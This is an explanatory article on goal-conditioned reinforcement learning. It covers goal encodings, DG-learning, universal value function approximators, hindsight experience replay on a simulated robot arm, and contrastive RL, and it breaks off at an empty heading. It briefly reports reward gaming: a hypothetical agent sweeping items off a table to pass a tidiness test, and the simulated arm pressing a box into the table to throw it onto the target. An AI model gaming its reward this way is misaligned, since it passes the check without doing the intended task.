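# Goal-conditioned policies in reinforcement learning: what counts as a goal, how it is represented, and who chooses it

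## What a goal-conditioned policy is

A goal-conditioned policy is a learned rule for choosing actions based on what an agent currently observes and a goal for it to reach, so the same rule produces different behaviour for different goals. A robot arm with such a policy can push a box to any of a thousand spots on a table, whereas an ordinary learned controller would need new training for each spot. Goal-conditioned policies belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The idea of conditioning a policy on a goal dates from the early 1990s, and researchers have since applied it to robots, video games and models that read images and text.

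### Reinforcement learning without goals

In a reinforcement-learning problem, an agent interacts with an environment in discrete time steps. At each step the environment is in a state s, a complete description of whatever matters for what happens next. The agent receives an observation o, which may show only part of the state, and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward r, a single number. *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) gives two examples: the reward in a game might be the points won or lost on each turn, and the reward in a race might be −1 for every time step, so that the fastest finisher ends with the highest total.

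The policy π is the agent's rule of behaviour, and π(a|o) is the probability that the agent takes action a after observation o. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, meaning one run from start to finish. Most methods give later rewards less weight using a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 now. A value function estimates the return from a given state, or from a state and an action, if the agent follows some policy from there on. An agent with an accurate value function for state–action pairs can choose the action with the highest value, which is why much of the field's effort goes into value functions rather than into policies directly.

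*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview, distinguishes the state from the observation. The world has a hidden state that generates observations, and the agent has an internal state that it updates with each new observation. When an observation reveals everything, all three are the same, and authors write them as a single letter s. Many papers on goals make this simplification, which does little harm in toy problems.

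### Adding the goal

In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward function never changes, and the designer's purpose appears nowhere else. The goal-conditioned version makes the reward depend on a goal g, and gives g to the policy as an input. The policy becomes π(a|o,g), the notation that Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, also use. The agent's objective is then

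J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g) ], with g drawn from p(g).

The objective is the discounted sum of rewards for a goal, averaged over many goals drawn from the distribution p(g) and many runs of the policy with the drawn goal as its second input. The choice of p(g) matters a good deal because a policy can have a high average score while always failing at goals that are rare under p(g). If the maximum score is the same for every goal and one goal is drawn 1% of the time, a policy that always fails at that goal loses only 1% of the attainable score.

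In the formula, the reward depends on the state s, while the policy receives only the observation o. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets up the problem this way. The reward uses the state because a goal usually concerns how things are, and the same observation can fit several states. For example, if the goal is "the key is in the drawer" and the drawer is closed, a camera picture looks the same whether or not the key is inside, so a reward computed from that picture alone would be the same in both cases. The policy has to use observations because in operation it has only what the sensors supply, perhaps with some memory of earlier observations.

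### The two halves of a goal, and the states it names

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, defines a goal g as a pair. The pair consists of a goal encoding, which is a compact description that the policy receives as input, and a goal-achievement function, which measures whether, or how nearly, the agent has reached the goal. The distinction is useful because the two parts can come from different sources and may not match. A person might encode a goal as the sentence "tidy the table" but judge it with a test that checks only whether the table is empty. An agent could then pass the test by sweeping everything onto the floor.

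In the simplest case, a goal specifies a subset of the possible states, as *ViSA* (2026) states. The achievement function returns 1 for states in the subset and 0 for all others. A reward like this, given only for success and not for getting closer, is called a sparse reward.

Even a small environment allows a huge number of goals. In a grid of five rows and five columns with one key, the agent stands in one of 25 cells and either holds the key or does not, which makes 50 states. The goal "in the far corner with the key" is met in 1 of them, "in the last column" in 10, since it leaves open both the row and the key, and "holding the key" in 25. The 50 states have 2⁵⁰ subsets, about 1.1 quadrillion, and nearly all of them are arbitrary combinations that no one would ask for. A list of 50 yes-or-no marks could encode any of these subsets, but an agent that practised a million goals a second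 would need more than 35 years to try each once. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states. Every usable goal space, the set of goals that an agent can be asked or can ask itself to pursue, is therefore a selection from the possible ones.

Designers usually make the selection through the encoding. In the scheme that Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe in their survey, a function φ maps each state to the features that goals are about, and the agent succeeds when φ of its new state lies within a small tolerance ε of g. On the grid, the choice of φ settles which goals exist at all:

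| What the encoding specifies | Number of goals | States in each goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| row, column and key | 50 | 1 | in the far corner with the key |
| column only | 5 | 10 | in the last column |
| key only | 2 | 25 | holding the key |
| row, column and key, with "any" allowed for each | 108 | 1 to 50 | all three of the above |

Even the last and most expressive of these encodings cannot represent "in one of the four corners", a sensible goal made up of 8 states.

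Suppose now that the key is in the middle row of the first column and the agent is in the centre cell with empty hands. It can move in four directions or pick up a key in its own cell. The best action is to move right if the goal is "in the last column" and left if it is "holding the key". The observation is the same in both cases, so a policy without g cannot choose the best action in both. With a reward of 1 on success, an episode that ends there, and γ = 0.9, a goal-conditioned policy earns 0.9 for the first goal (two moves, with the reward discounted once) and 0.81 for the second (two moves and a pick-up, with the reward discounted twice). Its average is 0.855 if the two goals are equally likely. A policy that does not receive the goal could always fetch the key first and then cross the grid. It would still earn 0.81 when the goal is the key, but only 0.53 when the goal is the last column,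 for an average of 0.67.

### Goals, rewards, tasks and skills

A goal differs from a reward function in two ways. First, a goal also includes an encoding, without which the policy cannot tell which reward is in force. Second, one goal can go with several reward functions, which define the same outcome but pose quite different learning problems. For a target position, Liu and colleagues describe both a sparse reward of 0 or 1 and a dense reward equal to minus the remaining distance. The dense reward gives the agent something to learn from on failed attempts, but it can also trap the agent when the only route to the target first leads away from it, because moving away lowers the reward.

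The word "task" covers more than "goal". In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) say that a new goal changes only the reward, while a new task may also change the environment's dynamics (what actions do). Asking the grid agent to reach another corner gives it a new goal, and making the floor slippery gives it a new task because its moves then have different effects. Usage is looser in practice, and Liu and colleagues call different goals different tasks. Colas and colleagues define a skill as a goal together with a policy that reaches it. An agent can therefore have a goal without having a skill for it, as is normal at the start of training.

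### Goals that no single state can settle

The goal "visit A, then B" is a set of trajectories, or whole sequences of states and actions, rather than a subset of the 50 states. When the agent is in cell B, its position and whether it has the key don't show whether it has passed through A. Colas and colleagues give "jump twice" as an example of such a time-extended goal and mention the usual solution of adding a record of the past to the state. One extra bit for "A has been visited" turns the 50 states into 100, and the goal becomes a subset of two states, in which the agent is at B with the bit set, with or without the key. If the agent must be ready for any pair of cells, adding a bit for each of the 25 cells increases the number of states to about 839 million, even after excluding those that mark the current cell as unvisited.

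A goal can also be a level of return. "Score at least 10" is a condition on the total reward of an episode, and many different trajectories satisfy it. Unless the state includes the running score, no single state shows whether the agent has met the goal. Other goals require a particular action. Taylor-Davies and colleagues, who study agents gathering fruit on a grid, define a goal as a set of single transitions with a reward attached. "Collect apples" covers every step in which the agent starts next to an apple, takes the action "collect", and ends with the apple collected. An apple that another agent picked would not count, although the resulting state might look much the same.

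Language is a way of encoding goals, so sentences do not belong in this list, or at least not in the same way. The sentence "holding the key," for example, describes a subset of 25 states. Language can express goals of any of these kinds, which is a large part of its appeal.

### What the second input gains

A goal-conditioned problem can be seen as just an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with a single reward function, if we treat the pair (s, g) as one enlarged state and keep g constant through each episode. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) defines the transitions so that the enlarged state moves from (s, g) to (s′, g) with the probability that s moves to s′, and never to a pair with a different goal. The grid with its 50 single-state goals becomes a problem with 2,500 states, and any standard algorithm will run on it.

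The construction is correct, but a learner that treats the 2,500 pairs as unrelated ignores two useful facts. First, actions have the same effects whatever the goal, so a step taken for one goal is evidence about how to reach all the others. Hindsight relabelling, which trains on a past attempt as if what it achieved had been its goal, relies on this. Second, goals can be similar. The way to the last column in row 2 is nearly the way to the last column in row 3, so a learner that has practised one should have a fair idea of the other before its first attempt. Since the beginning, researchers have tried to share experience across goals and to generalise to new ones, roughly in that order.

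Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced an algorithm called DG-learning for goals that change while the agent is at work. Her example elsewhere is a delivery robot that receives one destination after another. A companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, sets out the method. It has no reward function at all. The agent keeps a table DG(s, a, g) with its estimate of how many steps it will need to get from situation s to goal situation g if it starts with action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. After a step from s to s′ it corrects the entry:

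DG(s,a,g) ← (1 − α) · DG(s,a,g) + α · (1 + minₐ′ DG(s′,a′,g)).

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and one plus the lowest estimate from the agent's new state, with the learning rate α setting the weights. To act, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimated number of steps to its current goal. The update doesn't depend on which goal the agent was pursuing when it moved, so Kaelbling uses each step to update the entries for every goal g at once. With this all-goals updating, DG-learning needed about a tenth as much data as Q-learning, the standard method of the time, when goals changed.

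That result came from a synthetic environment, and Kaelbling conjectured but did not prove that the estimates converge. The method also needs a large table, with one entry for every combination of situation, action and goal. For the grid with its five actions, that means 12,500 entries, compared with 250 for a single goal. The table grows with the square of the number of situations. To reduce its size, Kaelbling proposed a second algorithm that stores step counts only for nearby situations and a few landmarks, and steers towards one landmark after another. In a preliminary test, it ran more than three times as fast and learned more quickly at first, but settled at a somewhat lower level of performance because the landmarks constrained its paths.

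The *Horde* architecture let many small learners share experience on a physical robot. Sutton and colleagues called these learners demons. Each had its own reward function and policy, and all of them learned from the same stream of sensor data. In one experiment the robot turned left, turned right or stopped at random for 100,000 steps of a tenth of a second, which took under three hours. Meanwhile, eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading, such as a proximity sensor, a magnetic sensor or wheel speed, and in tests all eight performed close to the best possible. A single demon that controlled the robot during its own training needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight in succession would have taken about 200,000, only twice as many as training them together. However, further demons could have learned from the same data without any more robot time. *Horde* has no goal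 input g. Each demon is a separate function, so maximising a ninth sensor reading would require training a new demon from scratch.

Schaul and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced the collection with one function. Their universal value function approximator, V(s, g; θ), estimates the return from state s under goal g with a single set of parameters θ. In its main form, one neural network turns the state into a short vector, a second does the same for the goal, and a simple combination of the two vectors, such as their dot product, gives the value. Because the goal is an input, the function can also estimate returns for goals it was never trained on. The estimate's accuracy depends on where the new goal lies. When the training goals were a random half of all the states in a small maze, performance on the other half reached what the paper calls a useful level. When the training goals all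 lay in three rooms of a four-room maze and the test goals in the fourth, the resulting policy scored 24% on a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and optimal behaviour 100%. This result depended on the network having seen the fourth room's states during training, though never as goals.

A partly wrong estimate can still be a good starting point for training. In another maze, a function trained on one set of goals performed well on new ones after 1,000 further samples, while training from scratch took 100,000. The paper also tests the method on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where each pellet is a goal, encoded by its coordinates. After training on 29 pellets, the function produced value maps for 5 others that resemble the maps from a *Horde* with 150 demons, although the paper compares only pictures of the maps, not game play.

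Later work has kept this framework. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) still defines the field by a single policy for many target states and credits Kaelbling and Schaul for it. Schaul and colleagues deliberately side-stepped "the thorny issue of where goals come from" and the question of how to represent them, and later work has left both open.

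Goal-conditioned systems differ in what a goal can be, how it is encoded for the policy, who or what determines success, and who chooses the goal. In Ms. Pac-Man, a goal can be to eat a particular pellet, encoded as a pair of screen coordinates. The researchers defined the reward function that determines success and chose the list of goals. Who chooses the goal is the hardest of these to pin down, because the answer depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Taylor-Davies and colleagues note that most systems work with pre-specified goals, while some recent ones generate their own. Colas and colleagues count an agent as autotelic, or self-directed, if it selects its own goals, and they observe that moving the goal-selection mechanism inside the agent's boundary can often make an ordinary system autotelic. By that standard, a program that draws at random from a list of pellets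 sets its own goals, even if a person wrote the list.

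## Object positions as goals: a robot arm and hindsight experience replay

In 2017, a group at OpenAI trained a simulated robot arm to move an object to whatever position it was given as a goal. The simulated arm was modeled on one from Fetch Robotics, with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment and the training method, which lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by treating the outcome as if it had been the goal. The method became a standard tool, and researchers still build on it in 2026.

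### A goal as a point in space

The goal space is ℝ³, so a goal g is three coordinates for the place where the object should be. The goal-achievement function is a predicate f_g, a test with only two possible results:

f_g(s) = 1 if the distance between s_object and g is at most ε, and 0 otherwise.

Here s_object is the object's position in state s and ε is a fixed tolerance. The state also includes the arm's joint angles, the object's rotation and all the velocities, but the goal specifies only the object's position, so a box that reaches the target upside down still counts as a success.

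The method also requires a mapping m from each state to a goal which that state satisfies, so that f_m(s)(s) = 1 for every s. When goals are object positions, m(s) is just s_object. This mapping serves the same purpose as φ in the grid example above.

The arm has three tasks. In pushing, the fingers stay locked, so the arm has to shove or roll a box across the table. In sliding, the target is out of reach on a long, slippery table, and the arm has to hit a puck so that friction stops it at the target. In pick-and-place, the target is in the air and the arm has to grasp the box.

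| Task | Where the object starts | Where targets lie | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 30 × 30 cm square under the gripper | the same square | 7 cm |
| Sliding | 20 × 20 cm square under the gripper | 60 × 60 cm square centred 40 cm from the gripper | 20 cm |
| Pick-and-place | 30 × 30 cm square under the gripper | above the same square, 10 to 45 cm up | 7 cm |

These tolerances are generous. The objects are 5 cm wide, so an attempt can leave a box more than its own width from the target and still count as a success. In sliding, a puck that always stopped in the middle of the target area would be within tolerance for about 35% of the targets.

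### Why a sparse reward teaches so little

At each step, the arm receives a reward of −1 if the object is outside the tolerance and 0 if it is inside. The usual alternative is a dense, or shaped, reward, which takes work to design. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite an earlier project that needed a cost function with five carefully weighted terms to stack one brick on another. A sparse reward like the arm's specifies only the outcome. In The Register's *Wanna build an AI robot?* (2018), Peter Welinder, one of the paper's authors, gave the example of a robot that pours wine. He wanted to tell it how much wine should be in the glass, without listing the movements.

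An agent that never reaches its goal receives −1 at every step, whether its arm narrowly misses or just waves in the air. As OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* explains, a constant reward contains no learning signal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the agent has n steps to turn a random starting row into a random target row. With 13 bits there are 8,192 possible rows, and an episode visits at most 14 of them, so an untrained agent has at best a 1 in 585 chance of hitting the target. With 40 bits the chance is at best 1 in 27 billion. A bonus for visiting new states doesn't help much, because there are far too many to visit.

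### Replaying a failure with another goal

The paper's own analogy is a hockey shot that passes to the right of the net. The shot failed, but it would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, and a player can learn from that. Hindsight experience replay applies the same reasoning to every episode:

1. Draw a starting state and a goal g, and run the policy with g as its input for one episode.
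2. Store every step of the episode in a replay buffer, a large memory of past experience, together with g and the reward.
3. Pick one or more goals g′ that the episode did achieve. The simplest choice is m(s_T), where s_T is the final state.
4. Store every step again with g′ in place of g, and recompute each reward using f_g′.
5. Train on random samples from the buffer, then collect more episodes.

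Steps 3 and 4 are the hindsight relabelling. A three-bit example shows the effect. Suppose the agent starts at 000 with the goal 011, flips the first bit, then the second, and stops.

| Step | Reward for the original goal, 011 | Reward for the replay goal, 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 → 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 100 → 110 | −1 | 0 |

Under the original goal, both steps receive a reward of −1. If the agent never succeeds, its value estimates for all actions fall towards −50, the value of receiving −1 forever at the paper's discount factor of 0.98, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another. Under the replay goal, if the episode ends on success, flipping the second bit in 100 is worth 0, and flipping the first bit in 000 is worth −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1. The agent has thus learned a correct two-step route to 110.

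The agent still hasn't reached 011, but its value function is a neural network that takes the goal as an input, like the approximator of Schaul and colleagues. After enough relabelled episodes, the network can learn the general rule, which is to flip the bits that differ from the goal, and apply it to goals the agent has never reached. A standard algorithm solved the bit-flipping problem only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it solved the problem up to 50 bits, where there are about 1.1 quadrillion possible targets and the agent can have reached hardly any of them.

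### Why the algorithm has to be off-policy

Only an off-policy algorithm can learn directly from the relabelled data in step 4, because the agent chose its actions to reach 011 and might have acted differently if the goal had been 110. Off-policy algorithms can learn from behaviour produced under another goal or by another policy.

Q-learning and its descendants meet this condition. For a step from s to s′ with action a, the algorithm moves its estimate Q(s,a,g′) towards

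r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′,g′),

the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action for g′. The agent's reason for taking action a doesn't enter into it, just as in Kaelbling's all-goals updating. The bit-flipping agent used DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. The arm used DDPG, a relative for continuous actions in which a second network supplies the best next action.

On-policy algorithms improve a policy using actions it has just chosen for the same goal, so relabelling breaks their assumptions. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, derived a correction that multiplies each reward by a weight, the probability of the preceding actions under the new goal divided by their probability under the old one. Because this weight is a product over many steps, it easily becomes tiny. If each of 50 actions is 10% less likely under the new goal, the weight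 is about 0.005. In preliminary experiments the exact correction made learning unstable, so Rauber and colleagues normalised the weights across episodes and accepted some bias. Crowder, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Experience Replay Accelerates Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that relabelling greatly sped up PPO, a popular on-policy algorithm, but they tested it only on one predator-prey game of their own design.

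Swapping goals can cause problems even with off-policy algorithms. OpenAI notes that it distorts the distribution of the training data, which could in theory destabilise learning, although the researchers did not see this happen. Where outcomes depend on chance, relabelling can also credit an action for a result that was due to luck.

### What the arm learned

Without relabelling, DDPG solved none of the three tasks. With a bonus for rarely visited states, it made some progress on sliding but none on the other two. With relabelling, the arm solved all three almost perfectly. Training took about two and a half hours on eight processor cores for pushing and for pick-and-place, and six hours for sliding.

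The results depend on which goals the replay uses. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared using the object's final position with three other strategies, each of which adds k relabelled copies of every step. The "future" strategy uses positions that the object reached later in the same episode, "episode" uses positions from any point in that episode, and "random" uses positions from the whole of training so far. All except "random" nearly solved pushing and pick-and-place at every k. Only "future" nearly solved sliding, and it worked best with k at 4 or 8. This makes sense because the current step may have helped to bring about a later position, while the episode usually never reached a position taken from another episode, so most copies with such goals earn −1 again. At k = 4, one step in five in the buffer still has its original goal. Above k = 8, performance fell because original goals had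 become too rare.

Relabelling also produces a kind of curriculum without anyone designing it. Early in training, the arm's clumsy movements leave the object only in places that are easy to reach, so the replay goals are easy. As the policy improves, the arm moves the object to harder places, which also become replay goals. The agent's behaviour therefore determines many of the goals it trains on, although people still fix the distribution of goals it has to pursue.

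*Hindsight Experience Replay* also reports training with the same target in every episode, to test whether the method helps when only one goal matters. Relabelling still gave much better results than plain DDPG. But the arm learned faster when the targets varied, so the paper recommends training on many goals even if only one matters.

The most surprising result in *Hindsight Experience Replay* is that the arm failed at all three tasks with every shaped reward tried, with or without relabelling. These rewards were based on the object's distance from the target or on the change in that distance. The paper suggests two reasons for the failure. A shaped reward measures something other than success, so an agent can improve its score without getting the object inside the tolerance. It also discourages exploration, because an arm that can't yet control the box mostly pushes it the wrong way and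 loses reward. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

That is good evidence against simple distance rewards on these tasks, but weaker evidence against shaping in general. *Hindsight Experience Replay* acknowledges that every problem has some reward that makes it easy, but that finding it takes expertise. In OpenAI's later tests on a simulated hand turning a block, relabelling with a dense reward did learn, but less well than with a sparse one.

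### Trials on a physical robot

"Hindsight Experience Replay" also tested the pick-and-place policy on a real Fetch arm without further training. A separate neural network estimated the box's position from the robot's head camera. The policy succeeded in only 2 of 5 trials because it had trained on exact positions and was sensitive to small errors in the estimate. After it was retrained in simulation with random noise of about 1 cm added to the observations, it succeeded in all 5 trials.

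Five trials can't establish a success rate with any precision. A policy that works 70% of the time would still succeed five times in a row about one time in six. The set-up was also less demanding because the camera located the box only once, at the start. The policy then acted in a simulation that started from that estimate, and the real arm copied the simulated joint angles step by step. The policy could not have responded if the real box had slipped. The trials do show that movements learned entirely in simulation from a sparse reward could work on real hardware, which the authors believed was a first for behaviour this complicated.

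### What people had to supply

The arm learned how to move objects, but people defined nearly everything about its goals. They chose object positions as the goal space, set the tolerance, wrote the mapping m and fixed the distribution of targets. The method also requires a reward function that can score any step against any goal afterwards, which is easy in a simulator where the object's position is always known.

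The distribution of targets mattered more than expected. At first, no policy learned pick-and-place. Training worked once half of the episodes started from a single recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. "Hindsight Experience Replay" reports that this later became unnecessary when some of the targets were placed on the table and the rest in the air. Presumably the easier targets on the table taught the arm to handle the box before it had to lift it.

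The predicate f_g also needed a correction. In the pushing task, the arm learned to press the box into the table, which the simulator's soft contacts allowed, so that the contact forces threw the box onto the target. This satisfied f_g. Hindsight Experience Replay added a penalty for objects that penetrate each other, so the reward for pushing no longer depended only on reaching the goal.

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, measured how much a hand-written mapping helps. Their agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, to move cubes and other objects with a simulated arm. When each replay goal was an entire recorded state, including the arm's pose and all the velocities, the agents succeeded in 24.5% of trials on average. When a person reduced the goals to the coordinates relevant to the task, the success rate was 60.6%. The paper's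 own method, which trains one policy on many subsets of coordinates and uses an extra input to mark which coordinates count, reached 55.0%. A person still has to choose the coordinates, but can do so after training and can change them without retraining. In a maze where the state was little more than a position, the three approaches scored within half a point of each other.

### Relabelling in 2025 and 2026

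The original tasks are still used as benchmarks, and relabelling still greatly improves success on them. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) report in *ACDC* that plain DDPG succeeds in 9% of pushing trials and 7% of pick-and-place trials, compared with 99% and 88% with relabelling. Their own system, which also selects the most useful episodes to replay, reaches 100% on both. Simulated hands with 24 degrees of freedom are much harder to train. When the goal is both a position and an orientation for a block in the hand, the success rate is 4% with relabelling alone and 25% with *ACDC*. Such goals are still as easy to write in coordinates, but an untrained hand rarely produces outcomes that are useful to relabel.

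Other recent work adapts relabelling. *SUN* (2026) uses it for the original reason, that the early replay buffer contains almost only failures, though in that work a reward of 1 for reaching the goal worked better than −1 at every step before it. *AgentHER* (2026) relabels failed runs of language-model agents. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relabels failed robot attempts with sentences that a second model infers from video.

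Hindsight relabelling works less well when the arm rarely touches the object. Suppose a robot in a large room has to move a block, but in a typical early episode never gets near it. The block ends where it began, so relabelling makes its starting position the goal, and every step counts as a success whatever the robot was doing. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such episodes teach the robot to leave the block alone, which is right only if the block is already in place. They keep a relabelled episode only if the robot influenced the object. They test this with a learned model that predicts whether the object would have moved differently without whatever was acting on it. With this filter, agents needed as little as a quarter of the data in simulated pushing, air hockey and kitchen tasks.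 The problem affected the 2017 experiment less because the gripper started directly above the small square where the object lay.

### Where coordinates run out

In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) call hindsight experience replay the ubiquitous relabelling method for rewards that only mark success. They also say it is limited by its assumption that a function can map each state to the one goal it achieves. An object's position fits this assumption, but "wash up the dishes" doesn't, because many arrangements of clean dishes satisfy it and each arrangement also satisfies many other goals. To express it as a set of coordinates, someone would have to decide which coordinates of which dishes matter and how to represent a plate's cleanliness as a number.

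Their test environment is Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode, so a particular map position or screen is useless as a goal. Instead, they defined 512 conditions, such as holding five pieces of wood or standing next to a furnace, that the game can check from a single observation. Relabelling with achieved goals improved the basic algorithm only marginally. As an alternative, they returned to Kaelbling's all-goals updating, using a network that outputs values for all 512 goals at once. This method does clearly better and runs only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time. Relabelling every step with every goal would be 264 times slower than the new method. However, the network needs a finite list of goals, and people had to write every condition on it.

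## Whole states and images as goals: contrastive reinforcement learning

A goal can be an image of the desired outcome, like those from the agent's own camera, or, in a simulator, a complete recorded state. Any situation the agent can observe can then be a goal. Nobody has to list the features that matter, or write a test for each goal as people did for the 512 conditions in Craftax. Contrastive reinforcement learning, introduced in 2022, trains a policy on such goals without a hand-written reward. The agent learns to recognise which situations tend to follow from which actions.

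### Success without a tolerance

The robot arm in the 2017 experiments succeeded if the box came within 7 cm of a target point. A goal photograph doesn't specify a tolerance, and requiring an exact match is impractical because a camera almost never produces the same picture twice. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this problem for continuous spaces. As the tolerance ε shrinks to zero, so do the probability that a policy with any randomness in its actions will reach the goal and the value of every state.

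Using probability densities solves this problem. Suppose a puck stops at a random point on a line 100 cm long. It has a 10% chance of stopping in a 10 cm window around the middle, a 1% chance for a 1 cm window and a 0.01% chance for a 0.01 cm window. Dividing each chance by the window's width gives the same density, 0.01 per centimetre, however narrow the window is. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) applies the same correction to rewards, enlarging the reward for reaching a small region as the region shrinks.

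### Distance between compressed images

An earlier approach was to keep the idea of distance but find a better measure than the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images. If a puck covers 30 pixels on a plain table and doesn't overlap its target at all, 60 pixels are wrong, 30 where the puck is and 30 where it should be. The count is the same whether the puck is 10 cm or 50 cm from the target, so the agent gets no credit for moving it closer. The arm also covers far more pixels than the puck, so it dominates the comparison.

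Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, first compressed the pictures with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder turns each picture into a short vector and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of the picture from it. The reward was minus the distance between the vectors of the current picture and the goal picture. During training, the agent generated its own goals by drawing random vectors from the distribution the autoencoder had learned. People chose the goal pictures for the tests.

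With this method, a physical arm whose only input was camera images learned to push a puck to within 4.5 cm of its target, on average over 15 trials, after about 25,000 samples of experience. Hindsight relabelling with pixel distance averaged 14.9 cm. In simulation, a policy trained with two pucks did just as well when a scene contained one or none. An image has the same number of pixels however many pucks it shows, whereas a fixed list of coordinates would have had missing entries in those scenes.

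However, an autoencoder learns only what images look like, not what actions can do. Two spots on either side of a thin wall can look almost the same from above, even if the route around the wall is long. A reward based on the distance between the autoencoder's encodings would trap a robot at the wall, as other dense rewards can.

### The probability of a future state

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, replaced closeness in appearance with the chance of getting there. For a state s, an action a and a goal state g, they define the discounted probability of g as a future state. Counting from the state that follows the action, it is

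p(g|s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ pₜ(g|s,a), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

Here pₜ(g|s,a) is the probability (or, in a continuous space, the probability density) that the agent is in g exactly t steps after taking action a in s. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. At γ = 0.9, the next state has a weight of 0.1, the one after it 0.09 and the third 0.081. If the agent is certain to reach g on the second step and stay there for good, p(g|s,a) is 0.9. If it is certain to be in g on the second step but at no other time, p(g|s,a) is 0.09. Maximising this quantity therefore favours policies that reach the goal soon and stay there.

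The quantity p(g|s,a) is also a value function. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that it equals the expected return when the reward at each step is 1 − γ times the density of reaching g on the next step. This reward requires no tolerance or measure of distance. The agent never has to calculate this reward because it can estimate p(g|s,a) from recorded behaviour. To sample a future state, it draws a delay t with the weights above and looks up the state it was in t steps later.

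### Telling a real future from a random one

The estimate comes from a guessing game. One neural network, the state–action encoder, turns s and a into a vector u(s,a). A second, the goal encoder, turns a state g into a vector v(g) of the same length. Their dot product f(s,a,g) = u(s,a) · v(g) is the critic, a score for how well g fits as a consequence of taking a in s. Training repeats four steps:

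1. Pick a recorded step (s,a).
2. Draw a delay and take the state g⁺ that the agent reached after that delay, which is a real future of the step.
3. Take a future state g⁻ of some other step, picked at random.
4. Adjust both encoders to raise the score of g⁺ and lower the score of g⁻.

The function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) turns the score into a probability that the state is a real future, and training maximises

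log σ(f(s,a,g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s,a,g⁻))).

The best possible critic follows from a short calculation. For a given step (s,a), a particular state g turns up as a real future with density p(g|s,a) and as a random state with density p(g), its density among the future states of all recorded steps. The score for g therefore has to maximise

p(g|s,a) · log σ(f) + p(g) · log(1 − σ(f)).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p(g|s,a) · (1 − σ(f)) = p(g) · σ(f). Since σ(f)/(1 − σ(f)) = eᶠ, the best score is

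f\*(s,a,g) = log [ p(g|s,a) / p(g) ].

Suppose that g has a discounted probability of 0.20 after one action and 0.05 after another, and that its overall probability, p(g), is 0.10. The critic's score is log 2, about 0.69, for the first action and log 0.5, about −0.69, for the second. These scores correspond to a probability of 2/3 that g is a real future after the first action and 1/3 after the second. Since p(g) is the same for both, the first action scores higher only because it is more likely to lead to g.

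Scores cannot be compared across goals. A rare state with an overall probability of 0.001 and a probability of 0.004 after the first action would score log 4, or 1.39. This is twice the score of g, even though the action is fifty times more likely to lead to g.

The ratio also removes the need for a tolerance. The chance of landing in a tiny region around g is roughly the density times the size of the region. That size appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the ratio does not go to zero as the region shrinks, even though both chances do.

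The agent acts using a goal-conditioned policy trained to choose actions with high critic scores for goals drawn from its past experience. Step 2 of the game is hindsight relabelling. In the 2017 method, relabelling supplied data to a separate algorithm that learned values from rewards, whereas here the critic learns only from the relabelled pairs.

### Where the estimate is loose

The critic learns from runs in which the agent was pursuing many different goals. Its p(g|s,a) therefore describes the agent's average behaviour, while the policy needs an estimate of what will happen if the agent pursues g from now on. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round of training still improves the policy, up to a small error, but only under restrictive conditions. The states and actions must fit in a table, the critic must be perfect, and the agent must discard runs whose actions would have been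 much more or less likely had it been pursuing the state it actually reached. Discarding runs sometimes made results worse in their tests, so they left this step out of the main experiments, which the guarantee therefore does not cover.

Many later systems use a different loss, InfoNCE, which trains the critic to pick the one real future state out of a batch. The loss depends only on how the scores for the same step differ across the batch, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. The best critic is therefore log [ p(g|s,a) / (p(g) · c(s,a)) ] for an arbitrary function c. If c were 8 for the better action in the example and 1 for the worse one, their scores would be log 0.25 and log 0.5, and the agent would choose the wrong action. Eysenbach and colleagues add a penalty that keeps c close to 1.

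### First results with states and pictures

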